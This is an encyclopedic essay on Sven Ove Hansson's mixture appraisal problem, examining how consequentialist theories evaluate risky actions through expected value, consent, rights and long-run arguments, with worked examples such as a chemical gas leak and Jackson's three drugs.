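# The mixture appraisal problem: how consequentialism values risky actions

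## Outcomes, prospects and expected value

The mixture appraisal problem is the question of how a moral theory that evaluates outcomes should evaluate actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Most important decisions are of this kind, such as whether to operate on a patient who might die or license a chemical plant that might leak. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the problem to object to consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by the value of their consequences. He argues that the value of a risky action does not follow from the values and probabilities of its possible outcomes, because it also depends on who bears the risk, whether that person agreed to it and what the agent intended. Hansson (2004) called the same problem the "causal dilution problem" in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. The problem matters for cost–benefit analysis, the law of recklessness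 and negligence, and decisions to deploy AI systems, because each requires someone to decide what chance of harm to other people is acceptable.

An *outcome* is one complete way things could turn out if someone takes an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She may end up dry but encumbered, wet, or dry with her hands free, and which outcome occurs depends on both her choice and the weather, which she doesn't control. A description of an outcome can stop at facts like these, or at who lives and who dies. It can also include the act itself and the agent's identity and motives, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explicitly leaves open. How much the description includes matters because a consequentialist can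 meet some objections by adding more to it.

A *prospect* is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. Hansson calls such a set a "probabilistic mixture" of outcomes, which gives the mixture appraisal problem its name. If the probability of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home gives the walker a 0.6 chance of getting wet and a 0.4 chance of staying dry with nothing to carry. An action whose result is certain has a prospect with a single outcome of probability 1.

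Writers differ on whether the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, the degrees of belief that her evidence supports, or objective frequencies. On any of these views, exact figures are rare. Hansson points out that the only clear cases of known probability involve objects such as dice and coins that everyone takes to be fair, and that people who use a single figure elsewhere have chosen to simplify their problem. He directs his objection to consequentialism at the easy case, in which the probabilities and the values of the outcomes are both well determined, so it does not depend on this difficulty.

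### Expected value and expected utility

Suppose that an industrial process carries a 0.01 chance of an accident that kills five people and a 0.02 chance of a different accident that kills one, and that at most one of these accidents can happen. The expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07.

The most likely result, with a probability of 0.97, is that nobody dies. The figure of 0.07 deaths is an average, not a possible outcome. Across a thousand such processes, the expected total is about seventy deaths, though the actual number could be higher or lower.

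The *expected value* of a prospect is likewise a sum: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. If only deaths matter here and each is equally bad, the process has an expected value of −0.07, where one death has a value of −1. A fuller assessment would also count what the process produces, the injuries it causes and anything else that makes its outcomes better or worse.

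*Utility* is a less settled word than value. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth century's best-known utilitarians, meant pleasure or happiness by it. Contemporary decision theorists usually mean a measure of preference, so that one thing has more utility than another for a person if she prefers it. The philosopher John Broome instead takes utilities to measure which things are objectively better. On any of these readings utilities are numbers that represent how strongly an outcome calls for preference over its rivals, and they enter the same formula. The *expected utility* of an act *A* is

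EU(*A*) = Σ *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*o*) × *U*(*o*),

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*o*) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *A*, and *U*(*o*) is the utility of *o*.

The size of these numbers matters as well as their order. Suppose the walker assigns a utility of 10 to being dry without an umbrella, 5 to being dry with one and 0 to being wet. With a 0.6 chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so she should leave it. To support this kind of calculation, a moral theory must therefore determine how much better one outcome is than another, as well as rank them from best to worst.

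An outcome's utility does not have to equal its goodness. Suppose someone thinks that the goodness of an outcome is the total welfare in it, and sets its utility at the square root of that total. An even chance of 100 units of welfare or none has an expected value of 50 units, but its expected utility is half of 10, which is 5. A guaranteed 36 units has a utility of 6, so she prefers it to the gamble, even though the gamble has a higher expected value. She is cautious about welfare and still follows expected utility theory exactly. Expected utility can properly be called "expected value" only where the utilities match some independent measure of how good the outcomes are.

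### Why consequentialists need a ranking of prospects

*Consequentialism* is the view that actions are right or wrong according to the value of their outcomes or prospects. The classic utilitarians, Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, and that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes other versions that also count knowledge, friendship, freedom or fairness as goods, and versions that give extra weight to people who are worse off. In all of them, only consequences bear directly on whether an act is right. A past promise, for example, counts in classic utilitarianism only through the effects of keeping or breaking it.

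A consequentialist might judge each act only by its actual outcome. The same entry tests this idea with the case of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. On this view, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this but add that she is not to blame, since she could not have foreseen the crash.

That reply may be good enough for judging Alice's action in hindsight, but it cannot help her decide at the ticket counter. The consequences have not happened yet, so she can only compare prospects. One is a very probable safe journey with a tiny chance of disaster, and the other is whatever is likely to happen to a teenager who stays on the street. A consequentialist who wants to advise her needs a way to rank these prospects as well as the outcomes in them. Consequentialists usually rank prospects by expected value.

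In a case devised by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor named Jill can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot find out which is which. Given all the facts, she ought to prescribe the cure, and philosophers call this the *fact-relative* or objective "ought". Given her evidence, she ought to prescribe drug A, although she knows that it is not the best of the three. This is the *evidence-relative* "ought", which is the one the mixture appraisal problem concerns.

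Drug A has the highest expected utility, which matches the natural verdict on Jill's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a utility of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. Drug A then has an expected utility of 90, while drugs B and C, each with an even chance of curing or killing, have an expected utility of 0.

### What "risk" means

In everyday speech a risk is, loosely, a situation in which something bad may or may not happen. Technical writers use the word in several narrower senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes with examples about smoking. The word can mean an unwanted event, as when lung cancer is called a risk that smokers face, or the cause of such an event, as when smoking is called a health risk. It can also mean a probability, as in "the risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life is about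 50 per cent". In professional risk analysis it most often means *expected severity*, the probability of the unwanted event multiplied by its severity. If severity is measured in deaths, the industrial process described above has a risk of 0.07. Decision theorists also speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are not.

Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the seventeenth century, but the habit of calling them "risk" is much younger. It entered risk analysis through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). The US Atomic Energy Commission began the study in 1972 to estimate the danger to the public from accidents at commercial nuclear power plants, and Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. About fifty plants were running,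 and none had yet had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity, so his team could not estimate the danger by counting casualties. Instead, the team broke each imaginable accident into a chain of more ordinary failures, estimated how often each failure occurs, and combined the estimates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regards the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which now plays a major role in how it regulates nuclear plants.

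To compare reactors with other dangers, Rasmussen's team defined risk as the frequency of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences. It used car accidents as an example. Americans had about 15 million of them in 1971, and one in 300 killed someone, which gives a risk to society of 50,000 deaths a year. Dividing by a population of 200 million gives the average person a yearly chance of about 1 in 4,000 of dying in a car accident. The team knew that such averages hide differences between groups. In the 1967 figures for fatal falls, almost three in four of the dead were 65 or older, so the average chance for the whole population was accurate for neither the old nor the young.

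The team also pointed out that, under this definition, an accident that happens once a year and kills one person has the same risk as one that happens once in 10,000 years and kills 10,000, namely one death a year. Yet people generally regard the rare disaster as worse. The team suggested that much of this aversion comes from a mistaken belief that if a disaster is possible at all, it is likely. It did not claim that its numbers settled whether nuclear risks were acceptable, which it thought a broader part of society should judge.

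Expected severity has since become the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, and some risk analysts accept no other. Hansson has warned that this redefinition makes a disputed moral rule look like a truism. In the everyday sense of the word, "choose the smaller risk" is sensible advice that leaves open what makes one risk smaller than another. Once "risk" means expected severity, the same advice becomes a rule to minimise expected harm, which a reasonable person might reject even though it still sounds obvious. Someone who would pay more to prevent the rare disaster than the yearly death now appears to have misjudged the size of a risk, when she may have understood the figures and disagreed about what matters. Hansson describes a similar slide in research on "risk perception", where investigators compare the "subjective risk" that people report with an "objective risk"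 that is just the expectation value.

The technical senses of risk leave out who creates a danger and who has to live with it. As Hansson puts it, risks are "taken, run, or imposed". A climber who goes up a cliff alone takes a risk with her own life. A *risk imposition* is an action that exposes someone other than the agent to a possible harm, such as driving through a town or running a factory whose fumes drift over other people's houses. The term does not imply that the action is wrong. Many risk impositions are permissible, and the person at risk may have agreed to some of them.

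When several people are at risk, an assessor can evaluate the risk *ex ante*, by looking at each person's prospect before the uncertainty is resolved, or *ex post*, by looking at the distributions of benefit and harm that could result. If fumes from the factory will kill exactly one of a hundred neighbours, and each is equally likely to die, then ex ante each neighbour has a 1 in 100 chance of death, while ex post one is dead and ninety-nine are unharmed.

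## Hansson's mixture appraisal problem

Moral philosophers mostly discuss cases in which everyone knows what each action will bring about. Hansson complains that ethics "still lives in a Newtonian world" in this respect. He asks what happens when people apply a moral theory to an uncertain world. If a theory gives verdicts on things whose properties are certain, what verdicts does a suitable extension of it give on things whose properties are uncertain?

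That is the general version of his problem. In the probabilistic version, the decision-maker knows the probabilities, and the problem is to determine the theory's verdicts on probabilistic mixtures of the actions or outcomes it already covers. A verdict can be any moral status, such as forbidden, permitted, required, good, or better than some alternative. Because the mixtures can be of actions, the problem also arises for theories of rights and duties that do not rank outcomes.

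Driving is a simple example. Almost any moral theory implies that running over a pedestrian is wrong and that driving home without hurting anyone is fine. A real journey carries some chance of each, and these two verdicts do not determine whether the driver may set out. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, which follows Hansson's argument closely, most people would condemn driving with a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian but accept it at 1 in a billion, since otherwise nobody could drive. A moral theory ought to explain this difference and indicate roughly how much risk is acceptable.

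Hansson presented the problem in a 2002 lecture, which he published in 2004. He then called it "causal dilution", a name that suggests uncertainty weakens the link between an action and its results. That link can also weaken when an action is only one of several causes of a result, but he set this kind of dilution aside. He discussed the same difficulty in the journal *Erkenntnis* in 2003. He gave the problem its present name in *Difficulties for Moral Theories*, the second chapter of his book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He remarked there that philosophers had made only a few attempts to apply moral theories to risk systematically, so he had to investigate what the theories might be capable of. His negative verdicts therefore depend on how well he constructed solutions for each theory, and a defender of the theory may be able to construct a better one.

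### The argument

Hansson's target is a division of labour between two groups of philosophers. Moral philosophers work out how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Decision theorists take those values as given and work out how a rational person should act when she does not know which outcome will occur. If a moral philosopher has settled the values of two outcomes, X and Y, a decision theorist can tell her the value of a 50 per cent chance of each without asking her any further moral question. Hansson thinks that this view is so conventional that people seldom state it, and he calls it "grossly misleading". His argument against it has four premises and a conclusion:

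1. Moral philosophers assign values to outcomes that are certain.
2. Decision theorists derive the value of a mixture of outcomes from those values and the probabilities, and from nothing else.
3. The right moral appraisal of a risky action also depends on who creates the risk, who bears it, whether that person consented and what the agent intended.
4. The values and probabilities of the outcomes do not settle these further matters.
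5. Therefore, nobody can derive the right moral appraisal of a risky action from the values and probabilities of its outcomes alone.

Premises 1 and 2 describe a practice, and the conclusion rests on premises 3 and 4. If both are true, two actions can match in the value and probability of every outcome and still deserve different appraisals. A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so the conclusion rules out every formula that uses only values and probabilities, not just expected value. One case in which expected value gives the wrong answer would be enough to reject that formula alone.

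Hansson writes that it makes a moral difference whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune for myself. Suppose that the chance of death is the same, that the two lives are equally valuable and that the money will go to my children in either case. The values and probabilities are then identical, but most people would still say that I may risk my own life for the money and not a stranger's, at least without asking.

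Hansson also questions why anyone should expect the derivation to work. People make moral judgments both about outcomes that are certain and about risky options, but the decision theorist keeps only the first set and replaces the second with whatever the formula yields. Hansson finds no good reason to think that judgments about certainties are always more reliable, and he points out that people often have more experience of uncertain options. He accepts that the two sets of judgments constrain each other, but he thinks that a person's judgments about certainties may be compatible with several conflicting sets of judgments about risks. He recommends adjusting both sets to reduce the tension between them, a process he calls "consolidation", and he doubts that it is ever complete.

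A decision theorist can answer that people handle small probabilities badly, which is a reason to correct their judgments by calculation. Rasmussen's team explained much of the aversion to rare disasters this way. This answer works where a judgment rests on a misunderstanding of the figures, but not in the example of the fortune, where someone can understand the figures perfectly and still think the two gambles differ.

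### The unreinforced bridge

A consequentialist who judges acts only by their actual outcomes condemns Alice for buying the bus ticket and does not need to derive anything from probabilities. Hansson calls this view *actualism* and cites the philosopher Lars Bergström's discussion of it. He tests it with the example of an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, there is a 50 per cent risk that the bridge will collapse. She leaves it as it is and the bridge holds, so according to actualism she did the right thing.

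Alice was unlucky after making a sensible decision, while the engineer's bad decision turned out well by luck. If a second engineer had made the same choice about an identical bridge and it had collapsed, an actualist would have to say that the first engineer acted rightly and the second wrongly, although they had the same evidence and did the same thing.

Actualists can accept these verdicts and say that their sense of "right" has little to do with good judgment. Hansson's more serious objection is that actualism can't guide the engineer before the transport crosses, just as it couldn't guide Alice at the ticket counter. If actualists want to offer advice, they need another principle, and they face the original problem again when they try to state it.

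### The gas leak

Expected utility does give the decision-maker advice, and Hansson argues that she may reasonably reject it. His main example is a serious gas leak in the machine-room of a chemical factory. Only one available person is competent to repair it. If the manager sends him in immediately, he will complete the repair but will then face a 0.9 risk of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to let the gas out into the environment. The repairman will then be in no particular danger, but each of 10,000 people nearby will face a 0.001 risk of being killed by the gas. The expected numbers of deaths are

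repairman: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

neighbours: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

A manager who wants to minimise expected deaths must send the repairman in. Hansson concedes that this is also a fairly safe way to minimise the number of people who actually die. He is right if the neighbours' fates are independent, because the chance that fewer than two neighbours die is then only about 1 in 2,000, whereas sending the repairman in kills at most one person. Suppose instead that the wind will carry the gas either to everyone or to no one. Releasing it then has a 0.999 chance of killing nobody and a 0.001 chance of killing all 10,000. The expected number of deaths is still ten, but releasing the gas would probably lead to fewer deaths than sending the repairman in.

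Hansson claims that it would be rational for the manager to release the gas, not that she must. She may want to avoid treating one person unfairly and infringing his rights. Many readers will think that this does not justify about nine additional expected deaths. In his entry on risk for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson gives a version in which the difference in expected deaths is much smaller. One option exposes one person to a 0.9 probability of being killed, so the expected number of deaths is 0.9. The other exposes each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01, so the expected number is 1. Someone who follows expected utility and counts all deaths equally must still choose the option that will almost certainly kill a particular person, because it reduces expected deaths by 0.1.

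The gas leak example also raises the question of consent, which Hansson leaves open. The manager does not seem to infringe the repairman's rights if he understands the odds and volunteers, but she does if she orders him in against his will. In both cases, his chance of dying is 0.9, and so is the expected number of deaths.

The distribution of benefits can matter as much as the distribution of danger. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic advantages to the whole population outweigh the total harm to health. All of that harm falls on the people who live near the factory, and they receive a much smaller share of the advantages. An analyst who adds up the benefits and risks will approve the factory, because in her sum a large enough gain to one person can always make up for a loss to another. Hansson considers this implausible as a general principle. This objection to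 utilitarianism is old, and it would apply equally if the pollution were certain to make particular neighbours ill. Uncertainty makes the objection easier to overlook, since nobody can say in advance who the victims will be.

### Two thrown bricks

The entry on risk also gives an example about intention, in which one person throws a brick from a high building at somebody below, and another throws one without first checking whether anybody is below. Hansson writes that the moral difference between the two acts "is not obviously expressible in a probability calculus".

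A brick aimed at a person is more likely to hit someone, so the example is a strict test of premise 4 only if the probabilities are made equal. Suppose the first thrower is a poor shot and has a 1 in 100 chance of killing the person she aims at. The second throws into a quiet street, where the brick has a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone she has not seen. Each act then has a 0.01 probability of one death and a 0.99 probability of no harm, so the two acts have the same expected value. But the first thrower is trying to kill someone, while the second is careless.

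Hansson concludes that a reasonably complete ethics of risk must distinguish intentional from unintentional exposure, risks people take voluntarily from risks others impose on them, and imposed risks they accept from those they do not.

A utilitarian has a good reply to the brick example, which is that both throws are wrong because each endangers someone for no benefit, but the person who aims is more to blame. Utilitarians already separate wrongness from blame in Alice's case. On this reply, intention affects how we should judge the agent but not whether the act was right. Premise 3 is then false of intention if "moral appraisal" means only judging acts right or wrong.

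The same reply is much less convincing for consent. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 1 in 100 chance of killing the patient if the patient has agreed, but not if the patient has refused, even if the operation offers the same benefit. Consent here determines whether the act is permissible, so it is awkward to say that it affects only blame. A consequentialist can say instead that being operated on against one's will is itself a bad outcome, so the two operations have different outcomes. Hansson anticipates this move and denies that even a very full description of the outcomes would capture the moral significance of taking the risk.

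### Three separate complaints

These examples contain three different complaints about expected value, and they call for different replies.

One complaint concerns how deaths are spread across the possible outcomes. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 probability that one person will die with a 1 in 100,000 probability that fifty people will die. The first option has twice the expected deaths (0.001 against 0.0005), but a cautious person may prefer it because it cannot end in a large disaster. Expected utility rules out this preference if every death is equally bad and the badness adds up. It allows the preference if fifty deaths are more than a hundred times as bad as one. A consequentialist can therefore accommodate the cautious person by giving disasters a larger disvalue or by adopting a formula that gives bad outcomes extra weight. Either way,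 she still uses only values and probabilities, so the complaint counts against one formula but does not support Hansson's broader conclusion.

Another complaint concerns *who bears the risk*, as in the gas leak and the Swedish factory. A total leaves this information out. Suppose one option is certain to kill a particular person and another will kill one person whom a fair lottery picks from a hundred. Exactly one person dies either way, so the values and probabilities are the same, but only the lottery shares the danger equally. If a consequentialist records who is harmed in each outcome, she can capture this difference by assessing the options ex ante, person by person.

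The remaining complaint concerns who creates the risk, with what intention, and whether the person exposed to it agreed. A list of who lives and who dies in each outcome omits these facts, however detailed the probabilities are. To answer the complaint, a consequentialist has to either include these facts in her descriptions of the outcomes or deny that they affect whether an action is right.

Answering one complaint can leave the others unanswered. A formula that gives extra weight to disasters treats the two bricks alike, since each threatens one death with the same probability. Someone who compares people's chances of death one by one will avoid concentrating danger on the repairman, but will see no difference between a repairman who volunteers and one who is ordered in. Someone who counts the violation of consent as a bad outcome may still have no reason to treat one accident that kills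 fifty people as worse than fifty accidents that kill one each.

### Rights, duties and contracts

Hansson does not think consequentialism's main rivals do any better. Robert Nozick had raised the difficulty for theories of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If a harm would violate someone's rights, he asked, how slight a probability of that harm would also violate them?

If any probability of killing me is enough to violate my right not to be killed, you may not do anything that could possibly kill me, including driving in the town where I live. Hansson points out that this would make human society impossible. The obvious alternative is a probability threshold below which the right no longer applies. Nozick thought that defenders of traditional rights could not easily accept one. They hold that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so they recognise no minimum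 size of harm, and it would be odd for them to recognise a minimum probability.

Hansson admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a slight chance of a serious harm is different from a slight harm. But he thinks both difficulties arise because traditional theories of rights protect each person from others without compromise, and so contain no principled threshold below which a harm or probability is small enough to ignore. According to *Risk Ethics*, it is also implausible to fix a threshold without considering the benefits. Most people would allow an ambulance driver to impose more risk on pedestrians than someone driving fast for fun. Utilitarians can explain this easily, because they already weigh risks against benefits.

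Theories of duty face a parallel problem, since a prohibition on killing cannot extend to every act that makes a death very slightly more likely. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) examined theories that give some reasons infinitely greater weight than others, including theories with absolute prohibitions. He argued that when the probability that such a reason applies is neither close to zero nor close to one, these theories are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decision-making under uncertainty also describes constraints on what an agent may do, and the moral significance of imposing risks, as hard to fit into a theory of choice under uncertainty.

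Contract theories look more promising because they test whether the people affected would agree, and people can agree to a risk as well as to an outcome that is certain. If the test is actual agreement, however, everyone has a veto. You can stop me from driving through your town, and I can stop you from heating your house with coal because the smoke endangers my health. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates".

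If the test is hypothetical agreement, the result depends on how the imaginary parties choose under uncertainty. The contract theorist John Rawls supposed that they know nothing about their chances of holding any particular position in society, and argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi supposed that they have an equal chance of being anyone. If a fifth of the population will be migrant workers, each party gives herself a 20 per cent chance of being one and chooses the society with the highest expected utility. Hansson replies that if the parties agree only because they all use the same decision rule, that rule has solved the problem and the contract has added little. As far as he can see, nobody has shown that parties with different rules would reach a workable agreement about risks.

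Because of these failures, a person who accepts Hansson's objection to expected utility cannot simply switch to one of the standard alternatives, though the failures do not make expected utility any more attractive. Hansson instead asks when it is permissible to override a person's right not to be exposed to risk.

### Utilitarianism without expected utility

In the lecture, Hansson considered actualism and expected utility and concluded that utilitarians seem to have no plausible solution to the problem. He is more cautious in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he concedes that expected utility does not necessarily follow from utilitarianism, so an objection to expected utility may not reveal a defect in utilitarian thinking. Utilitarianism in a broad sense is a view about what makes outcomes good. A utilitarian can combine it with actualism or, in principle, with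 *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

In the comparison between one possible death and fifty, maximin selects the option that can kill only one person, as the cautious person wanted. In the gas leak, it recommends sending the repairman in, as expected utility does, because that can cause at most one death, while releasing the gas could cause 10,000. A utilitarian who adopted maximin would answer Hansson's complaint about disasters but would still send the repairman to a probable death.

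The concession also means that utilitarians need a separate reason to rank prospects by expected utility, if that ranking does not follow from their account of what is good. They most often argue that doing so produces the best results over many decisions. Hansson accepts this argument for road safety but not for rare or unique choices.

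## Why consequentialists take expected values

Hansson's verdict that utilitarians have no plausible solution is too harsh if they have an independent reason to rank prospects by expected value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theorists defend expected utility in two main ways. They argue that people who follow it get better results in the long run, and they prove that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions already follows it. Zhao points out in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that Frank Jackson simply called expected value "the obvious answer". Jackson's case of the three drugs helps explain why it seems obvious.

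### What the three drugs rule out

The case is a counterexample to the simpler rule of choosing the option most likely to turn out best. Jill knows that drug A is not the best of the three, so under this rule she would have to pick B or C and accept a 1 in 2 chance of killing the patient.

The rule goes wrong because it ignores how much better or worse each option could be. On the encyclopedia's figures, drug B does 10 units better than drug A if it cures the patient and 190 units worse if it kills him. Weighting these differences by their probabilities gives drug A the higher expected utility.

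Other rules also favour drug A. Maximin does, because the worst result of drug A is partial relief and the worst result of the others is death. Any rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight does too. The case therefore shows that a good rule must depend on how bad the possible outcomes are, but not that it must multiply values by probabilities and add them up.

In other cases, it seems much less obvious that we should rank actions by expected value. Zhao imagines an official who must respond to a deadly disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50 per cent chance of saving them all and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. The other will certainly save 400. The first saves 500 people on average, but many would choose the second, and Zhao thinks this seems permissible.

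He also imagines a donor who offers either to vaccinate ten children or to play a coin game. In the game, the donor tosses a coin until it lands tails, then vaccinates one child if tails comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four on the third, and so on. The expected number of children vaccinated in the game is infinite. If the number is capped at about eight million, the expected number is 12.5, still more than ten. Yet there is a 15 in 16 chance that the donor will vaccinate eight children or fewer. Someone who thinks playing is reckless will need an argument before she accepts expected value as the right guide.

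### The long run

Hansson illustrates the long-run argument with seat belts. Suppose a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Chance affects each accident, but there are so many accidents that its effects largely cancel out, and about 100 more people will die each year if belts are optional. If the deaths are independent, the probability that compulsory belts lead to more deaths in a given year is well below 1 in 1,000. A government that minimises expected deaths can therefore be almost certain that it is also minimising actual deaths.

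This reasoning does not apply to a unique or very rare choice. Hansson compares a 0.001 probability of an event that kills fifty people with a 0.1 probability of an event that kills one. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, so expected utility favours the first option if all deaths count equally. But the person who chooses it does not know that it will lead to fewer deaths, and there will be no later choices to balance a bad result. Hansson sees no compelling reason to follow the expected numbers in such a case taken alone.

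The defender can answer that nobody has to treat a choice in isolation. Hansson himself accepts that an official can make a "metadecision" to minimise expected deaths across a large group of choices, such as all regulations on car safety equipment. The official then has a reason to apply the rule even to a rare kind of accident. A larger group of choices can balance out larger disasters.

Hansson thinks this answer has two limits. The first is that, in practice, officials must divide their decisions into manageable groups, and the division can affect what they decide. For example, they may give the protection of workers from radiation a different priority if they group it with other radiation problems than if they group it with other dangers at work. The second limit would remain even if every human decision followed the same rule, because no number of decisions could balance out a nuclear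 war or an ecological disaster that threatened human life.

Zhao develops the idea of a policy more carefully. He first points out that many repetitions make a good result probable but not certain. If a hundred cities independently faced his disease example and all chose the risky response, there would still be a 2.8 per cent chance that they saved no more people than they would have with the safe response. A defender can't dismiss this possibility just because it is improbable, since a risk-averse person gives bad results more weight than their probabilities alone would.

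Zhao's own argument uses a long series of different, independent choices rather than one choice repeated. Each is between a safe option and a riskier one with a higher expected value. If the choices are of similar size, the expected advantage of always taking the riskier option grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the spread of possible results grows only with the square root of that number. After a hundred choices, the expected advantage is a hundred times as large, but the spread is only ten times as large. Zhao concludes that anyone who is not extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer always to take the option with the higher expected value. His example of extraordinary risk aversion is someone who would rather lose $5 for certain than face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10.

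Zhao still has to explain why a preference about the whole series should govern a single choice. He argues that a person should make the best plan for her life and stick to it, and that everyone should follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. Otherwise, people who play safe each time will end up with a series of choices they themselves think worse. He concedes that the first argument does not apply to someone with only a few decisions left, or to a choice whose stakes far exceed those of all the others combined.

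Wilkinson argues in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that these exceptions matter more than Zhao allows. He compares a donation that will certainly cure one person of blindness with one that has a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. The second has the higher expected value, 1.01 cures against 1. If a donor's utility is the square root of the number of people cured, she must face this choice more than 2,540 times before she prefers to take the gamble every time. If two options have the same expected value, such as one certain cure and an even chance of two cures or none, a risk-averse donor may prefer the safe one however often she repeats the choice.

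Wilkinson also argues that a moral theory most needs to get rare choices with very high stakes right. His examples include Harry Truman's decision about dropping atomic bombs on Japan and Norman Borlaug's decision to research new breeds of wheat. The long-run argument is therefore strong for routine safety regulation and weak for possible catastrophes, where a cautious person is most likely to reject expected value.

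It also does not answer Hansson's complaints about rights and consent. Zhao limits his argument to choices that violate no moral constraints, including constraints on exposing people to a risk of harm. If a thousand factories had a gas leak like Hansson's, and their managers all sent in a repairman, about 900 repairmen would die instead of about 10,000 neighbours. With so many factories, this policy would almost certainly save lives, but it does not follow that the managers may order the repairmen in.

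### What a representation theorem proves

The second defence applies even to a choice made only once. It starts from conditions on which options are permissible, which decision theorists call *axioms*. A *representation theorem* is a proof that if the permissible options satisfy these axioms, utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the permissible options are always those with the highest expected utility. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains that rational people need only act as if they were maximising expected utility, so they do not have to calculate it.

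The utilities in such a theorem come from the risks that it is right to accept. In Jill's case, partial relief has a utility of 90 on a scale from −100 for death to 100 for a cure. A drug with a 95 per cent chance of curing the patient and a 5 per cent chance of killing him also has an expected utility of 90. These figures imply that Jill should give up drug A for a drug that cures 96 per cent of patients and kills 4 per cent. The figures are only the encyclopedia's illustration, and no sensible doctor would take such a risk to treat a minor skin complaint. If Jill should accept at most a one in a million chance of death to turn partial relief into a cure, the utility of partial relief must be 99.9998.

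Some of the axioms require choices to be consistent across larger and smaller sets of options. For example, if choosing drug A is permissible when all three drugs are available, it must still be permissible when the pharmacy runs out of drug C. The three axioms that matter most for Hansson's problem concern probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states them informally.

*Continuity* means that if an option is impermissible, it remains impermissible when the probabilities change very slightly. Suppose it would be wrong for a doctor to withhold a perfectly safe painkiller from a patient. By continuity, it must also be wrong to withhold a painkiller with some extremely small chance of killing the patient. Someone who thinks that no amount of pain relief can justify any chance of death must reject this axiom.

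The *sure-thing principle*, from the statistician Leonard Savage, concerns events that the agent cannot influence. Suppose a hospital must choose between two vaccines before it knows whether an epidemic will arrive. If it ought to choose the first vaccine supposing the epidemic arrives, and also supposing it doesn't, then it ought to choose the first. Theorists usually need a stronger form, in which the first vaccine is also better overall if it is better in one case and equally good in the other.

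*Stochasticism* is the condition that only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter. If two choices offer the same prospects, the same options must be permissible in both. Hansson attributes a very similar practice to decision theorists in the second premise of his argument.

### Which axioms the complaints reject

A preference for avoiding disasters does not by itself violate these axioms, since utilities need not be proportional to the number of lives saved or lost. In Zhao's disease example, an official whose utility is the square root of the number of people saved chooses the safe response and satisfies every axiom. As Zhao emphasises, the axioms therefore support maximising expected utility but do not show that anyone should maximise expected moral value.

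The conflict arises if someone insists that every death is equally bad, applies this to small risks, and still wants to avoid large disasters. Imagine a regulator who is indifferent between

- one certain death and an even chance of none or two;
- two certain deaths and an even chance of one or three;
- three certain deaths and an even chance of two or four.

She nevertheless prefers two certain deaths to an even chance of none or four, because she wants to rule out the worst result. Given the sure-thing principle, this conflicts with her other preferences. She thinks an even chance of one death or three is as good as two certain deaths. She is also indifferent between one death and an even chance of none or two, and between three deaths and an even chance of two or four. By the sure-thing principle, making both replacements in the first gamble gives a prospect that is still as good as two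 certain deaths. This prospect has a 1 in 2 chance of two deaths, a 1 in 4 chance of none and a 1 in 4 chance of four.

She could get the same prospect by tossing a coin. If it lands heads, two people die, and if it lands tails, she faces an even chance of none or four. Compared with two certain deaths, the coin toss is equally good if it lands heads and worse, in her view, if it lands tails. The sure-thing principle then implies that the toss is worse overall, which contradicts the earlier result that it is equally good. She can avoid the contradiction by counting the fourth death as worse than the first, or by rejecting the sure-thing principle, as the philosopher Lara Buchak does.

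Consent and intention raise a different difficulty. If outcomes specify only whether a patient lives or dies, stochasticism requires the same verdict on an operation she has agreed to and an equally risky one she has refused. Changing the utility of death doesn't help, because it affects both operations equally. Someone who thinks only the first operation is permissible must either reject stochasticism or include more than survival in the outcomes.

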